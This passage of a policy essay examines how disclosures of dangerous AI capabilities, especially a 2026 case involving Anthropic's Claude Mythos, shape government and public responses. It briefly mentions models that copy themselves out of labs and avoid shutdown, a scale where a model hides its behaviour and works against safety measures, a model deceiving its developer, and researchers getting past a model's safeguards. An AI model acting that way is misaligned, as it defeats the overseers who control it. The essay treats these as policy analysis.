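people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who act in each group. If 3% sign a petition in one group and 6% in the other, 750 people per group are enough. If 1% attend a meeting in one group and 2% in the other, it takes about 2,300 per group, which is still within the range of the larger studies here. If attendance rises from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, it takes about 23,500. Petitions are popular with researchers partly because enough people sign them.

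A test on individuals would also miss something Yudkowsky thinks is essential, that everyone knows everyone else has seen the same thing. Researchers could get closer by showing the demonstration at public meetings in a randomly chosen half of, say, 40 towns, letting people talk about it afterwards, and comparing how many residents of each town joined a group or attended a council meeting. The estimate would be less precise than one from randomizing individuals, because it would compare only 20 towns with 20 others, however many people live in them.

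## What the evidence suggests for disclosing AI capabilities

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers, evaluators and governments with a dangerous AI capability to disclose have to reason from past cases. The most useful case is from spring 2026, when a company made a disclosure it had planned in detail and several governments reacted within weeks.

### Claude Mythos, April to June 2026

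On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

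Before the announcement, partners such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft had been using the model for weeks, and Anthropic had been talking to American officials. Anthropic gave details only of flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew in April. It also announced that more than 40 further organizations would use the model to check their own code for flaws, and that it would pay for up to $100 million of use.

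The Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve reacted the same day by calling the chiefs of the biggest American banks to an urgent meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders three days later. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

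By early May the White House was weighing an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A related plan, for the Pentagon to test models before government agencies use them, was in the works before Mythos, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

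Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but the White House called off the ceremony at the last minute after objections from the industry and doubts among his own advisers. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30 and let developers decline to give any. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also rules out its use to create mandatory licensing. CSIS points out that most large developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies.

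The toughest measure came ten days later, on 12 June, when the government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that Anthropic had released for general use. The government acted after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, explains that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company cut off access for everyone. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, noted that safety experts had been calling for a pause since ChatGPT's release, and that one might now have come from the White House. The pause lasted 18 days, after which Anthropic promised to let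 federal authorities test its future models before release.

Most of these responses favored restraint, but with a strong national slant. The June ban kept the model from foreigners, and Anthropic's announcement had argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. Many officials also wanted the model for themselves. Federal agencies rushed to get access, and the European Commission had secured an agreement with Anthropic by 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

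The public played almost no part. Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released eight days before the announcement. In late May, 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But people readily call an issue urgent when asked about it directly, and hardly anyone named technology when Gallup asked that spring about the country's main problem.

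*Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) provides the clearest sign of how little the story had spread. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults while the June ban was in force, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if the model was safe. In a Caltech sample of registered voters, only 47% had heard of Anthropic.

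The government did not follow voters on an issue where they did have a view. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, a week after Trump signed the voluntary order, whether government review of the most capable models should be required or voluntary. They favored required review by 65% to 22%. The technology executives who objected in May were far fewer, but they had the White House's attention when it mattered.

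### Five choices

It makes sense to tell the people who can repair the damage before telling everyone else, and this worked for the flaws Anthropic described, which were harmless by the time anyone read about them. But people who hear early can also shape the response, as Birkland would expect an industry with a head start to do. The news can also leak. The *Observer* broke the story of Dolly the sheep before *Nature* could, and a draft of the Mythos announcement got out about two weeks early, according to a podcast summary by AI Directory (2026). A laboratory that briefs anyone privately should have its public statement ready on the same day. This advice is based on only a few cases, but it is easy to follow.

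Of the choices involved in disclosing an AI capability, the form of the disclosure has the best evidence about attention. Similar technology drew far more notice once outsiders could check or use it, as with the Soviet missile test and then Sputnik, GPT-3 and then ChatGPT, and DeepSeek's V3 and then R1. But the later item in each pair was also better or more dramatic, and none of these cases shows that a more vivid form leads ordinary people to act.

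Companies that disclose AI capabilities start with less public trust than independent experts. Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, against 43% for independent experts. It is less clear whether this distrust changes how people respond to a warning. The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues can't settle this, because neither of its sources had a commercial interest. Having an outside evaluator confirm the result is probably worth the delay, since officials need to believe it even if the public isn't paying attention.

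The evidence on when to disclose is thin. Pusztai's claim about genetically modified potatoes took off only after the politics around it had changed, and no scientist could have scheduled that change. A laboratory can at least disclose a capability before its rivals have it. Logan Graham of Anthropic gave this reason for going public in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), saying the security industry needed to know that such capabilities "may come soon".

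Case histories strongly support pairing a disclosure with a remedy, at least as a way to influence what governments do. After Sputnik, American legislators passed versions of bills that already existed. The order of 2 June set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, which looks a lot like Anthropic's own project on a national scale. But people may distrust a remedy that comes from the company. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought the rules that AI companies propose for their industry mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protect the public. An evaluator or a university would be better placed to propose the remedy.

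### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is the main American disclosure law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it requires developers of the most advanced models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the role of any outside evaluators. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

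Developers must also tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures people and, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and from 2027 the state will publish anonymized yearly summaries, according to the National Law Review.

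A dangerous ability found in testing is probably not an incident under these definitions if nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive anyone. The developer would have to cover it in its risk assessments, but California's incident rules alone would not have required the Mythos announcement, and federal review is voluntary.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI lab finds that its unreleased model can guide someone with an ordinary biology degree through making a flu virus more contagious. Nobody has been harmed, and the lab knows of no rival model that can do the same.

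| Route | Nearest precedents | Likely reaction | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical paper | Bird flu papers of 2011–12; GPT-3 | Specialists argue for months and few others notice | Weak restraint |
| Public release | ChatGPT; DeepSeek's R1; Fable 5 | Great attention, little of it to the danger | Race, then abrupt restraint if the safeguards fail |
| Private briefing | Mythos | Officials act within days and ask for access | Either, depending on whom the laboratory briefs |
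| Incident report | Hugging Face break-in | Investigators and lawyers act, and the public hardly hears | Restraint, aimed at the company |

Publishing a paper about a dangerous AI capability would work less well than the bird flu precedent suggests. The flu researchers could stop work for a year because they shared funders and weren't competing for customers. AI companies do compete for customers, and no major laboratory paused after the open letter of 2023. Leaving out the method would help, but rivals would still learn that the capability exists and is worth looking for.

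Public release would reach the most people, but it would be the worst way to disclose AI capabilities. Nearly all users would notice only that the model was good at tasks like homework. Even if someone used it to make a virus, investigators might never trace the virus to AI. If researchers found a way around the safeguards before that happened, the government might shut the model down overnight, as it did with Fable 5.

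The effect of a private briefing depends largely on which office the laboratory calls first. Health officials would probably ask how to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Defence officials would want to know whether China has the same ability, and that question tends to lead to a race. A head start is also worth less for a biological capability than it was for Mythos, because a programmer can often fix a software flaw in days, while a new vaccine takes months.

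An incident report isn't really available yet, because there has been no incident. By the time there is one, somebody may be ill.

The precedents favour combining two of the routes. The laboratory would first brief health officials and the makers of synthetic DNA, bringing an outside evaluator's confirmation and a draft screening rule. It would then publish a paper that omits the method, on a date fixed in advance. This would probably lead to modest restraint within a year. It would not set off street protests, and a rival might still respond by speeding up its own work.

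### Whether to shock people on purpose

Some people who worry about AI want to go further and design demonstrations that frighten legislators. Politicians are bad at acting on forecasts, but the bank chiefs were in the Treasury on the day of the Mythos announcement. The Hugging Face story also seemed to persuade Engagious' focus groups. One idea is to catch a model trying to copy itself out of a laboratory, then let it continue inside a fake environment to show an audience how far it would go. Another is to have intelligence agencies name the signs of danger in advance, since officials take notice when a predicted sign appears.

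However, a demonstration that impresses a general may make him want the weapon. A demonstration can also raise a false alarm. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of any. It is harder to call Mythos a false alarm, because maintainers could inspect and fix the flaws. Others object that demonstrations are manipulative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman is a competitor, and his own company previewed a similar model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to a select group. The charge of manipulation is stronger against staged experiments, because the researchers choose the conditions and a sceptic can say they built the scenario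 to get the result.

Disclosing dangerous capabilities may not persuade sceptics. In a forecasting study that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run, people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe put the chance at about 0.1%. They expected to raise that estimate to only about 1% if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI. People who share its view argue that governments shouldn't wait for a warning shot, because it might come too late to reverse anything, people might not blame AI for it, or they might gradually get used to the danger. Police drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response. The events of 2026 are decent evidence for this view, since Mythos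 was about as clear a warning as anyone could hope for and led mainly to a voluntary order.

Refusing to wait doesn't give anyone a way to persuade a government. The biologists who met at Asilomar acted before any harm occurred, but they were restraining their own work. Supporters of a halt are asking governments to restrain some of the richest companies in the world, when hardly any voters rank AI as their top issue. Their argument is stronger as a reason to prepare now than as a plan that could work without the help of some event.

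The Seismic Foundation recommends starting with harms that people already worry about. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public cares little about an issue, officials and lobbyists settle it, which at present favours the companies. They think warnings of extinction put people off, because people avoid reminders of their own death and underestimate exponential growth. They expect campaigns about jobs and children, which people can relate to their own lives, to bring in more people, whose pressure could then support wider rules.

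The rules probably would not widen. California's law on companion chatbots, passed after a teenager's suicide, does not cover models that can design viruses. A campaign about jobs could win retraining money and stop there. One result from the AI Policy Institute's poll is more encouraging for Seismic. Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative came with safety standards, protections against extreme risks and help for workers. Some people who want to ban a data centre may accept limits on its AI instead. But the poll offered these protections together, so we can't tell which of them won people over.

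The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) presents a five-level severity scale for tracking loss of control over AI. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, one of the scale's designers, expects control to erode gradually and wants steady monitoring instead of "a rushed intervention in the middle of a dramatic crisis moment". The step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. At level 4 the model may be hiding its behaviour and working against the safety measures. The ban of June 2026 supports this approach, because a government with an agreed scale might have found a response between doing nothing and cutting off every customer.

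Routine reports are easy to ignore, though, as the Soviet missile announcement of August 1957 was. If nobody is obliged to respond to a level 3 report, it only creates a record for a later inquiry. The system would be much stronger if each level triggered a particular action, such as an outside inspection at level 3 and a stop to deployment at level 4, and if legislators agreed to this before anyone knew which company would be the first affected. Legislators may need some drama before they agree, so advocates of calm reporting probably need the occasional shock more than they would like.

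### What the Iraq War suggests about shocks

Whoever causes a shock, on purpose or not, doesn't decide who uses it. George W. Bush campaigned for president in 2000 on a "humble" foreign policy and against rebuilding other countries. His administration had several factions, and none dominated before September 2001. Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld belonged to a group whose members had pressed since the late 1990s for removing Saddam Hussein from power in Iraq. Secretary of State Colin Powell was wary of acting without allies, and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, was mostly concerned with Russia and China.

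The attacks of 11 September had no real connection to Iraq, but they made one group's outlook seem right. Cheney was terrified that terrorists would get biological or nuclear weapons, and Iraq was a hostile state with a history of making banned weapons. Ordinary Americans weren't demanding an invasion before the administration began to argue for one, although many were willing to support it. Much of the evidence was secret, so people outside the government deferred to officials, who turned out to be wrong. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

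A shock from AI could strengthen a faction in the same way, and the response could have as little to do with the event as the Iraq war had to do with the September 11 attacks. The factions already exist: some officials and executives want to build faster to stay ahead of China, others want licensing, and some campaigners want a halt. A serious hacking attack could strengthen any of them. In spring 2026 the opponents of regulation mostly won. They already had agreements with the companies and an argument about China, while the supporters of licensing had only an idea.

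The analogy is limited because Cheney and Rumsfeld were already in office and Iraq was already an enemy, whereas supporters of a halt to AI hold few powerful positions. The Iraq War's failure damaged its supporters for years, so a badly designed ban could discredit the people who had asked for it.

Having a plan isn't enough either. The State Department spent much of 2002 planning how Iraq would be governed after an invasion, but the Pentagon, which ran the occupation, largely ignored the work. After Mythos, the White House put the Treasury in charge of the new clearinghouse for software flaws and gave only consulting roles to the offices with most of the government's cybersecurity expertise.
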